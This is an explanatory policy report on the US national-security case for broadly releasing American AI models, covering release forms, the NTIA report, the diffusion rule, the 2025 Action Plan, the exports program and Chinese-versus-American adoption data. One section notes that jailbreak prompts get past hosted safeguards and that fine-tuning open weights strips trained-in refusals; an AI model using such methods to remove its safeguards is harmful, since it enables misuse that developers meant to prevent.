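# National-security arguments for broad release of American AI models

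## Forms of model release and the origins of the security case

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In Washington, access to the American models is a question of national security policy. Some officials, companies and analysts argue that the United States is safer when as many people as possible, at home and abroad, use its models. They argue that restricting the models would leave foreign users to Chinese suppliers, and that China would then gain political influence and more say over technical standards. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made much of this view official policy, though other parts of the government have since pressed developers to restrict their strongest models.

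"Release" can mean posting a model for anyone to download or selling access to it over the internet. A company gives up much more control when it posts the model for download, and arguments that hold for one kind of release often fail for the other.

### What a developer gives up

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The weights then determine how the model responds to any question. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can also change it for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

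An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, while a closed model's weights stay with the developer. Many people, including Meta's executives, call open-weight models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that the older meaning of that term also includes the code and the training data, which developers of "open" models often withhold. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch, but they can still repurpose it, which is what matters for security.

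Developers have four broad ways of making a model available, from the most closed to the most open:

| Form of release | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw it | Who can alter it | Who can run it privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Approved partners | The developer if it hosts the model, otherwise mainly the partner | The developer, by cutting off access or enforcing a contract | The developer, and partners as far as the terms allow | Partners that receive the weights |
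| Public hosted access | The developer or its cloud company | The developer or its cloud company | The developer; users only through tuning services it offers | No outside user |
| Open weights | Nobody, beyond each user's own machines | Nobody | Anyone | Anyone with enough computing power |

The rows overlap a little in practice, because a developer can move a model down the table in stages, showing it to vetted researchers first and widening access as problems come to light. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, described this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and noted that the research between stages can take weeks or sometimes years.

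With hosted access, users send questions to a server and get answers back, so the developer can see what they ask and close their accounts. OpenAI told NTIA that it had used this control to disrupt state-linked groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations. NTIA inferred from the same episode that hostile groups may choose closed models even when open ones are available. Customers can also lose hosted access. In June 2026 a US export-control order led one developer to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

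Open weights remove both that exposure and the developer's control. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can take a file down. A developer that cannot see how people use a model also cannot easily enforce its licence. The largest models are a partial exception, because most people who want to run one must rent data-centre hardware, and NTIA observed that legal takedown requests can be more effective there. A hospital or a bank may value an open-weight model because it can keep patient or client data on its own machines, but the same privacy also hides misuse.

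The form of release also affects safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. When a developer hosts a model, some of these safeguards run on its servers, where users can't change them. Users do find "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get past the safeguards, but the developer can watch for them and respond. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and remove the model's trained-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on new data. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which even well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards by fine-tuning.

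Some of a closed model's abilities can also be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Any paying customer can collect the outputs needed. Just Security's late 2024 essay *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* said that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes identified itself to users as Claude, the closed model of the American company Anthropic, and offered this as evidence of distillation. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because ordinary web text containing Claude's answers could cause the same error.

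### The case for withholding and the case for release

The argument for withholding models starts from the fact that a developer can release a withheld model later but can never recall published weights. If a published model turns out to help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, or to automate the search for exploitable software flaws, everyone who wants that help will already have a copy. Researchers may also discover such dangers too late, since they mostly study models that are already public. Publication can help rival states too. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow its military use of AI, but a country that obtains a finished American model no longer needs much of the computing that those restrictions are meant to deny. AI companies also spend heavily to prevent the theft of their weights, which publication gives away for free. Hosted access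 avoids the worst of these risks but not all of them, and for a sufficiently dangerous model the same reasoning supports limiting access to approved users or keeping the model inside the company.

Supporters of release can accept nearly all of that. They argue that withholding models also harms security, but slowly, so nobody can point to the harm on a given day. By their reasoning, release leads to adoption, adoption brings influence and shapes standards, and these in turn strengthen security.

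Release is supposed to bring adoption because models are expensive to build. NTIA reasoned that foreign governments and companies with access to a good American open-weight model may not bother to build their own, and may use models from rival countries "less, if at all". Adoption is then supposed to bring influence, because people who build on a model also adopt the tools and conventions around it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made this step explicit in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He predicted that one open standard would emerge worldwide, as had happened with the Linux operating system and with Android on phones, whether or not the United States took part. He meant a de facto standard, one that prevails because most people use it. Such a standard would become part of manufacturing, finance and infrastructure, and Clegg argued that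 American security and democratic values would fare better if its foundations were American.

Each step in this argument is an empirical claim, and some are stronger than others. NTIA hedged most of them with "could" and "may", and warned that applications built on American open weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values. The argument also depends on whether foreign users have other models good enough for the same work. If they don't, an American developer can keep its weights private, sell hosted access and lose little influence. Withholding the weights looks likely to lose much more influence if a good Chinese model is free to download.

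Publishing a model's weights should attract the most users, but it leaves Washington with no leverage over them. Hosted access preserves that leverage, so a cautious foreign ministry may decline the service.

### The argument before the Action Plan

The first full official treatment came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and existing open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet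 did, and that the added cyber risk was unclear. NTIA therefore recommended against restricting open weights "at this time" and urged the government to keep collecting evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones.

Advocates of open weights cited the NTIA report as support, but its support was conditional. NTIA set out the influence argument and then, over several pages, the opposite one. In 2024, many American open-weight models outperformed most closed models built elsewhere, which made them attractive to the developing countries Washington hoped to win over. They were just as attractive to China's military and AI companies, which could build on them and use the savings elsewhere.

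On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military purposes, a use Meta's licence prohibited. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the episode showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively barred American developers from releasing open-weight models.

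In his post, published the same month, Clegg announced that Meta was opening Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Oracle was already using it to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. These examples support the claim that American agencies can benefit directly from open weights by running them on their own secure machines, whatever models foreigners use. This claim is narrower than the one about global standards. Meta also had commercial reasons for its position. NTIA had noted that a company can use openness to set industry standards and entrench its dominance, while outside contributors work for free.

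The Just Security essay answered McCaul differently. It argued that China's military had gained little, because the model dated from early 2023 and China now had several of its own that matched or beat American ones. The question for policymakers, it argued, was whose models the rest of the world would rely on. This reply is persuasive about Llama because the model was old and substitutes were plentiful, but neither would be true of a new frontier model well ahead of anything in China.

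On 13 January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips, with no limits on sales to 18 close allies and national caps for most other countries. It would also have been the first export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the terms. Exporters would need a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations to a broad set of countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could deploy the weights abroad without a licence, except in countries under an arms embargo.

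The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models of any size. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, so the controls would loosen as open models improved. The exemption, as BIS described it, made no distinction by nationality, so in principle a strong Chinese release could have freed an American closed model from control. The rule also left hosted access largely uncontrolled. The text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from the AGORA archive of AI laws, let approved data centres abroad serve models to users over the internet, and stated that none of the conditions on those data centres prevented the intentional publication of weights. A developer could therefore publish a frontier model's weights without a licence, but might need one to send the same weights privately to a foreign customer.

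Biden's officials also wanted other countries to adopt American AI. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails". The officials hoped to achieve this while keeping frontier training and the most valuable weights in trusted hands, so it would be wrong to describe the rule as a policy of withholding that its successor reversed.

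That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Özcan and colleagues describe as comparable to a closed model OpenAI announced at about the same time. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead again within months, and then an update to R1 brought it close to them again. The security case's warning that Chinese models would fill any gap left by American ones had been partly a forecast until R1 let developers anywhere download a Chinese model close to the frontier. R1 did not establish the later steps of the argument, since a company does not come under Beijing's influence just by downloading a Chinese model.

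The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last of these reasons is a diplomatic version of the adoption argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries, an aim his predecessors could have endorsed. Although BIS had announced a rescission, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, which was still formally in effect in May 2026.

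Meta, meanwhile, had begun to waver on open release. At the end of July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company might have to be careful about which models it opened, given the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). A year later he was promoting open models again and, according to the headline of Fortune's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026), emphasizing the battle against Chinese rivals.

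## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and how it has been carried out

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three of President Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies but does not have the force of law, and much of it concerns subjects other than model release, such as electricity supply, building permits and job training. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which the White House divided into three "pillars". The first, on innovation, includes a passage on open-weight models, and the third, on diplomacy and security, includes a policy of exporting American AI. Both would make more American AI available abroad, but they imply different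 forms of release and leave the US government with very different amounts of control.

### The passage on open models

The White House began with three practical reasons for open models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed model's supplier. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to such a supplier. Academics often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. These are good reasons, but they apply regardless of who made the model. A hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers keeps its patient data in-house just as it would with an American one. These reasons alone don't show that *American* open models make the country safer.

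The plan's security argument for open models is only a few lines long. The White House wrote that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values", that open models could become global standards in academic research and "some areas of business", and that they therefore have "geostrategic value". This is a much smaller claim than Nick Clegg's prediction of a single worldwide standard. The White House did not explain how the United States would benefit if open models became standards in these fields, and a standard in academic research seems unlikely to give it much influence over a foreign government.

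A "leading" open model is the best one that anyone can download, and it may be well behind the best closed models. The country could therefore meet the goal of having leading open models without any developer publishing a frontier model. The White House also left developers to decide whether and how to release their models, and tasked the government with creating a "supportive environment". The Plan lists five actions for doing so, several of which involve the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models.

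| Recommended action | Who would carry it out | Intended beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power | Commerce's standards institute, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation, with industry | Startups and academics |
| Widen access to companies' computing, models, data and software | Technology companies, through the NAIRR pilot | Researchers |
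| Build a lasting organisation to operate the NAIRR | No agency named | Researchers and educators |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | The White House science office | Federally funded researchers |
| Bring interested parties together to promote the use of open models | NTIA | Small and medium-sized businesses |

In the first action, the White House wanted to create markets for computing power like those for commodities, where a buyer can purchase for immediate delivery at the going price (a spot market) or fix a price now for later delivery (a forward market). Customers who want a lot of computing power must often sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud companies, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. With these markets, a university laboratory could instead buy a few weeks of computing when it needed to. That might help people outside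 the big companies train or adapt open-weight models, though it would not give them the money to train a frontier model.

The five actions do not include paying anyone to build an open-weight model, asking a company to publish one, or protecting a company that does so from later restrictions. The fifth does not specify American models. NTIA could carry it out as written by persuading a small manufacturer to adopt open weights, and the manufacturer might then choose a Chinese model because it was the best one available for free.

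Elsewhere in the first pillar, the White House wrote that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare. It blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If that is right, releasing more or stronger models would do little for a hospital that has not yet found a use for the ones it can already get. The White House was also concerned with adoption by the armed forces, and asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American, rival and adversary security services had adopted AI. A country could fall behind on this measure even if it built the best models in the world.

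The plan's passage on open models drew more attention than its modest actions might suggest. FedScoop, which covers federal technology policy, called it a strong endorsement of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted the section. In VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, said many people were surprised to see open models among the administration's top priorities. His company benefits when developers publish more models, but Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) also described the support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was gaining from knowledge that Americans shared.

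### Exports, controls and tests in the third pillar

Those officials could find support for their view in the third pillar, where the White House called for the United States to turn its lead in chips, data centres and models into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment.

The alliance would rest on exports of what officials call the American AI stack, a package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The White House offered the package to every country willing to join the alliance. It wrote that leaving foreign demand unmet would be an "unforced error" that sent those countries to America's rivals, and that widespread use of American technology would stop the rivals from making allies dependent on theirs. In the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio said the aim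 was for the world to continue to "run on American technology".

This version of the argument does not require open weights. A foreign ministry that buys the whole stack may get its models through an American cloud service, which the supplier can monitor and shut off. The argument also depends heavily on what substitutes the buyer has. Few suppliers can provide chips comparable to the best American ones in large quantities, so a refusal to sell them hurts a buyer badly and may well push it towards whatever China can offer. Models are easier to replace, because a buyer can download a fairly good one for free.

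The White House also wanted to shape standards through diplomacy. It complained that bodies including the United Nations, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union had produced burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats were to argue in these bodies for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". Officials were evidently not relying on adoption alone, since they would have had less reason to negotiate over international standards if they had expected American models to set de facto ones everywhere.

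The controls in this pillar concern hardware. The White House recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, closer checks on buyers in countries from which chips might be diverted to China, and new export controls on the component systems of chipmaking machines. It wanted allies to adopt matching controls and was prepared to press them with tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It did not propose an export control on model weights or mention distillation in any of the three pillars.

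The plan called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. CAISI was also to examine rival countries' models for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence, which later led to findings on Chinese models. The White House reasoned that because America leads, the dangers in American frontier models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This reasoning assumes that rivals will catch up whatever Washington does, which is also a common argument for release. The same assumption equally supports withholding models for a period, since a government that sees a danger early can use the time to prepare.

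The biosecurity recommendations are an example of such preparation. The White House proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. This controls the laboratory supplies a would-be attacker needs, so it works the same way whether the attacker took advice from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. Any policy of publishing the weights of powerful models would have to rely on defences like this.

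### Where diffusion and control conflict

For most of the stack, the two halves of the policy support each other. If China is short of advanced chips, it has few to export, so controls on chipmaking equipment also protect the market for American AI packages. In its advice on the export programme, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called for controls on this equipment partly to limit China's ability to sell complete AI packages abroad.

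Open weights are harder to reconcile with the White House's aim of preventing adversaries from free-riding, since it described open models as free for "anyone in the world to download and modify". Its chip controls partly address this, because China would still need hardware to run an American model for millions of users. They do much less to stop a laboratory that wants to study the weights and build on them, or a military unit that needs only a few machines. Officials might also have replied that companies would publish only models too far behind the frontier to matter much. That may often be true, but such models would also bring less influence.

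The White House came closest to setting a rule on releasing models when it wrote in the plan that government and industry should "appropriately balance" the spread of cutting-edge AI with national security. Under that sentence, the plan recommends helping developers protect their innovations from hackers and disloyal employees. This protection makes sense for a company keeping its weights private but is pointless for one about to post them online.

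The Plan does not commit developers to releasing their best models, either as weights or through hosted access. It calls for CAISI to test frontier models but does not specify what result would justify delaying a release, or who would decide. Supporters of release and supporters of withholding can both quote it accurately. When the administration restricted one developer's two most advanced models in June 2026, it broke no promise in the Plan about frontier models, though the restriction fitted badly with the warning about unforced errors.

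### The American AI Exports Program

The export policy moved furthest. On the day the Plan was released, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete AI packages. The department announced the launch on 21 October 2025, the last day allowed, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* reported that the programme had faced delays and some confusion. Companies could not submit proposals until 1 April 2026, with a deadline of 30 June.

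Federal agencies have since begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, now calls the office that handles applications the National SI Center instead of the National AI Center (*National SI Center*, 2026). This is a change of wording, and the programme is still based on the same executive order.

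The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies apply as a consortium, and together they must cover five layers:

- chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or public administration

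An American company must lead each consortium. A "pre-set" consortium can apply without a buyer. It offers a standing package, and American officials add successful packages to a menu they show to foreign governments and companies.

The call has stricter rules on models than the Plan. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model is exempt from that requirement if a qualifying American company deploys, adapts and supports it, so an American firm could presumably build a package around a French open-weight model. Commerce will reject any consortium that uses an open-weight model from a developer in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. It is unclear whether this rule covers a model that an American company has made by further training a Chinese one, since the developer is American but the original weights are Chinese.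 The answer could matter a great deal to companies that have built their products that way.

The rules on hardware are looser. Commerce presumes a package is American enough if at least 51% of its hardware by value comes from the United States, but may accept less. A consortium must disclose any equipment from suppliers in countries of concern, but companies from those countries may not be its members, subcontractors or local partners.

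To accommodate countries that want their own AI industry, Commerce may also, in exceptional cases, let a foreign company provide the main hardware or the models in a package for its home country, as a "National Champion Enterprise". A government that distrusts American models could in principle buy American chips and security and run a domestic model on them. The United States would still make the sale and keep some leverage through the hardware, but it would give up the influence that the model is supposed to bring.

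Designated packages receive introductions to foreign officials, faster consideration of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. ITA states that a designated package may still fail to get a licence, a loan or a customer. The programme therefore leaves the existing controls in place and mostly gives its members faster treatment.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications to the export program. David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told Congress that this was probably three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He also described the contest with China as "a race America has to win". Commerce had planned to rule on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete. It named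 the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, four and a half months after applications closed.

One of the 33 came from the business-software company Salesforce. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that it contains Salesforce's cloud system running on American infrastructure, a subsidiary's tools for managing data, and AI agents that use either Salesforce's own xGen models or those of other companies. A buyer would get a service that an American company runs and can withdraw, which is very different from posting weights online. The call also does not require a package to contain a frontier model, so a consortium can qualify with an older or smaller one that suits the customer. The programme could therefore succeed completely without widening access to the most capable American models.

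### Doubts about what the programme adds

The 78 applications show that American companies want the government's help in selling abroad, but not that foreigners want to buy, since no applicant had to produce a customer. Even a signed contract would not show whether the buyer would have chosen the same American supplier without the programme.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) accepts the strategy behind the programme but warns that it could become a way of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. It calls on the administration to run the programme as economic statecraft. Before applications opened, CNAS had similarly advised spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. The Salesforce package illustrates the problem. Stan reported the company's claim that its technology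 already supported government work in more than 30 countries. The programme may win Salesforce new customers, but the company plainly did not need it to start selling to foreign governments.

Commerce partly anticipated the problem. In its call for proposals, it said that an application would generally be stronger if American involvement could change the decision of a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. This is the right test, but it is not a strict one, because the department reserved the right to approve packages for any foreign market, does not rank proposals, and promised to designate every package it found to be in the national interest. Since the number of places is not fixed, a package that would have sold anyway does not displace another, but it does take up the time of the officials who have to promote it.

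Those officials are few. At the hearing where Fogel spoke, officials raised concerns about whether the State and Commerce departments had enough staff for their growing commercial work. The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the programme abroad, has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel said that its offices nevertheless covered about 95% of the world's economic output. That is reassuring if the aim is to maximise sales, but less so if the contest with China depends on poorer countries, many of which presumably fall within the other 5%.

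The departments also measure success in commercial terms. Commerce told Congress of $428 billion in deals across all industries during 2025, and the State Department claimed more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January of that year. When the International Trade Administration opened the programme to applicants, William Kimmitt, the under secretary who oversees the agency, said the programme would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure rests on American "technology, standards, and values". The jobs depend on finding customers, but the second aim requires the kind of lasting alliance that the Plan described. A sales total reveals very little about whether such an alliance is forming, because a ministry may buy an American package this year for its low price and replace it with a Chinese one in three years.

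The programme also risks promoting packages that lack lasting demand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that had reportedly stalled. It urged the Commerce Department to look for evidence of lasting demand and to accept smaller and more varied packages, so that the wish to send a geopolitical signal did not override commercial sense. The programme has moved in that direction. An individual sale may use only some of the five layers, and a second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November 2026, lets companies seek support for a single deal. According to the department, these "on-demand" consortia need to supply only what that deal requires. Tying support to a real buyer should also make it easier to judge whether the government's involvement made a difference.

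### New controls in November 2026

The day before Commerce named the first 33 packages, its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Companies in China had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing the chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as compatible with promoting American technology around the world, much as the White House had paired export controls with promotion in the Plan.

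According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers chips unusually likely to be diverted. American companies building data centres in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

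That exemption favours access through American-owned data centres. A Brazilian firm can more easily rent computing power from an American company's data centre in Brazil than buy the chips to build its own. This arrangement gives Washington leverage, but it may also give Brazil a reason to look for other suppliers. The November rule formally rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rule, but it puts five countries in a second tier of its own, even though the Trump administration had objected to the second tier in Biden's rule.

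Other buyers have fared better. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Access to American hardware now depends heavily on which government is asking and who will own the data centre. Rescinding the diffusion rule also removes its planned controls on the weights of closed models. A company in Jakarta that cannot get a licence for American chips can still download an open-weight model from either country and run it on whatever hardware it has.

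## The contest for users between American and Chinese open-weight models

Advocates of broad release argue first that it wins users who would otherwise turn to Chinese models. By release, they usually mean open weights. Many of the same users could also buy hosted access to an American model, but most counts of open-weight use leave out hosted access.

Chinese models are well ahead in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2025, people had downloaded American models 177 million times and Chinese ones 97 million times. A year later, the totals were 723 million for American models and 1.15 billion for Chinese ones. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, at about the time the White House published the Action Plan. Lambert has a stake in the result because he builds open models and wants the United States to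 produce more of them, but other counts also show Chinese models ahead.

### What each count measures

None of the available measures counts users directly.

| Measure | What it counts | What can inflate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Bots and automated tests | Copies from other sites, and how much anyone uses a copy |
| Derivative models | Published models whose makers name the original | Spam and trivial adaptations | Adaptations that companies keep private |
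| Marketplace traffic | Text processed through one reseller | Free offers and very cheap models | Developers' own services, cloud platforms, private machines and consumer apps |
| Surveys and spending records | Companies that report using a supplier, or pay one | Small trials that count as adoption | Free downloads, and models hidden inside other products |
| Scientific papers | Papers that name or use a model | Studies that test every well-known model | Most commercial use, and anything too recent for publication |

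Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. Automated tests that fetch a small model every night add 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model once and runs it for all its staff adds one. Small models therefore dominate the totals. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's R1.

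Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. It had 942 million by March 2026, while all other Chinese developers combined had about 210 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. DeepSeek leads among very large models, but Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, the Chinese start-ups whose models often come closest to the frontier, account for a small part of the Chinese total.

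Derivative models are better evidence of deliberate choice, because someone has to do further work on the original. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, nearly all of it Qwen. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, put the number of Qwen derivatives at over 100,000. Some are unimportant, and Lambert and Brand attribute one early spike in the Qwen figures mostly to spam that their filters had missed.

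### The 30% figure and OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from its traffic. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of that traffic over the year to November 2025, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%. The share for Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30% in some weeks, and people often misquote that figure as their share of the world's AI use.

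Lambert and Brand used data from the same marketplace and found a Chinese share of 72.7% for January 2026. They counted only open-weight models, and only the ten most used each month, so the two results are compatible.

Chinese models have since stayed above their old peak, taking more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic in every week from 8 February 2026, and at times 46%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American companies bought there in mid-July, and that their share of all traffic had passed 60% by August. Aubakirova and colleagues had thought that open-weight models were settling at about 30% of traffic, but this proved wrong within months.

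Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models on the platform in the week ending 22 November 2026 were Chinese. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. The platform's total was 210 trillion, so about 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, which the comparison does not break down by nationality. A single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion tokens, almost a third of the total.

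Token counts are also a poor guide to what customers value. Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, compared DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. At those prices a customer can buy about 89 DeepSeek tokens for the price of one Claude token, and will probably use them less carefully. When weekly traffic rose by about 150%, Sinolytics attributed the increase to free offers of two models, one from Tencent and one from Nvidia.

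Spending on the platform is distributed quite differently from token use. The largest spending category is implementing software changes, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money, more than twice the share of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in second place. These figures come from *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site that had good reason to emphasize the Chinese models' token lead instead.

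### Hosted American models

Counts of downloads and derivative models exclude closed models. OpenRouter records only the small share of closed-model use that passes through it, so its data omit what companies buy directly from OpenAI.

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported spending data from Ramp, a business payments company. In July 2026 Anthropic had a 43.5% share among Ramp's customers and OpenAI 39.7%. Only 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI bought from the platforms that host open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic and OpenAI. These figures understate the use of open-weight models, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't pay a model supplier. They also cover American buyers, but the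 argument for release is mostly about foreign ones.

### Models in scientific papers

Scientific papers offer a view of model use in other countries, because researchers have to say which model they used. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of models. Software then filtered out papers that only mentioned a model or whose authors had only used a chatbot to polish the text. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a model in the research itself. Many of them compare several models, so Dunivin looked separately at papers that used a single model family, which the researchers had presumably chosen because it suited them.

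In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. Chinese models, mostly Qwen, accounted for 61% of those papers and therefore roughly 27% of all single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT family was still well ahead, at 44%.

The Chinese share depended heavily on where the authors worked. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model 37.1% of the time, against 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used open-weight models from other countries 18.5% of the time, twice as often as Chinese ones. The data are incomplete, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

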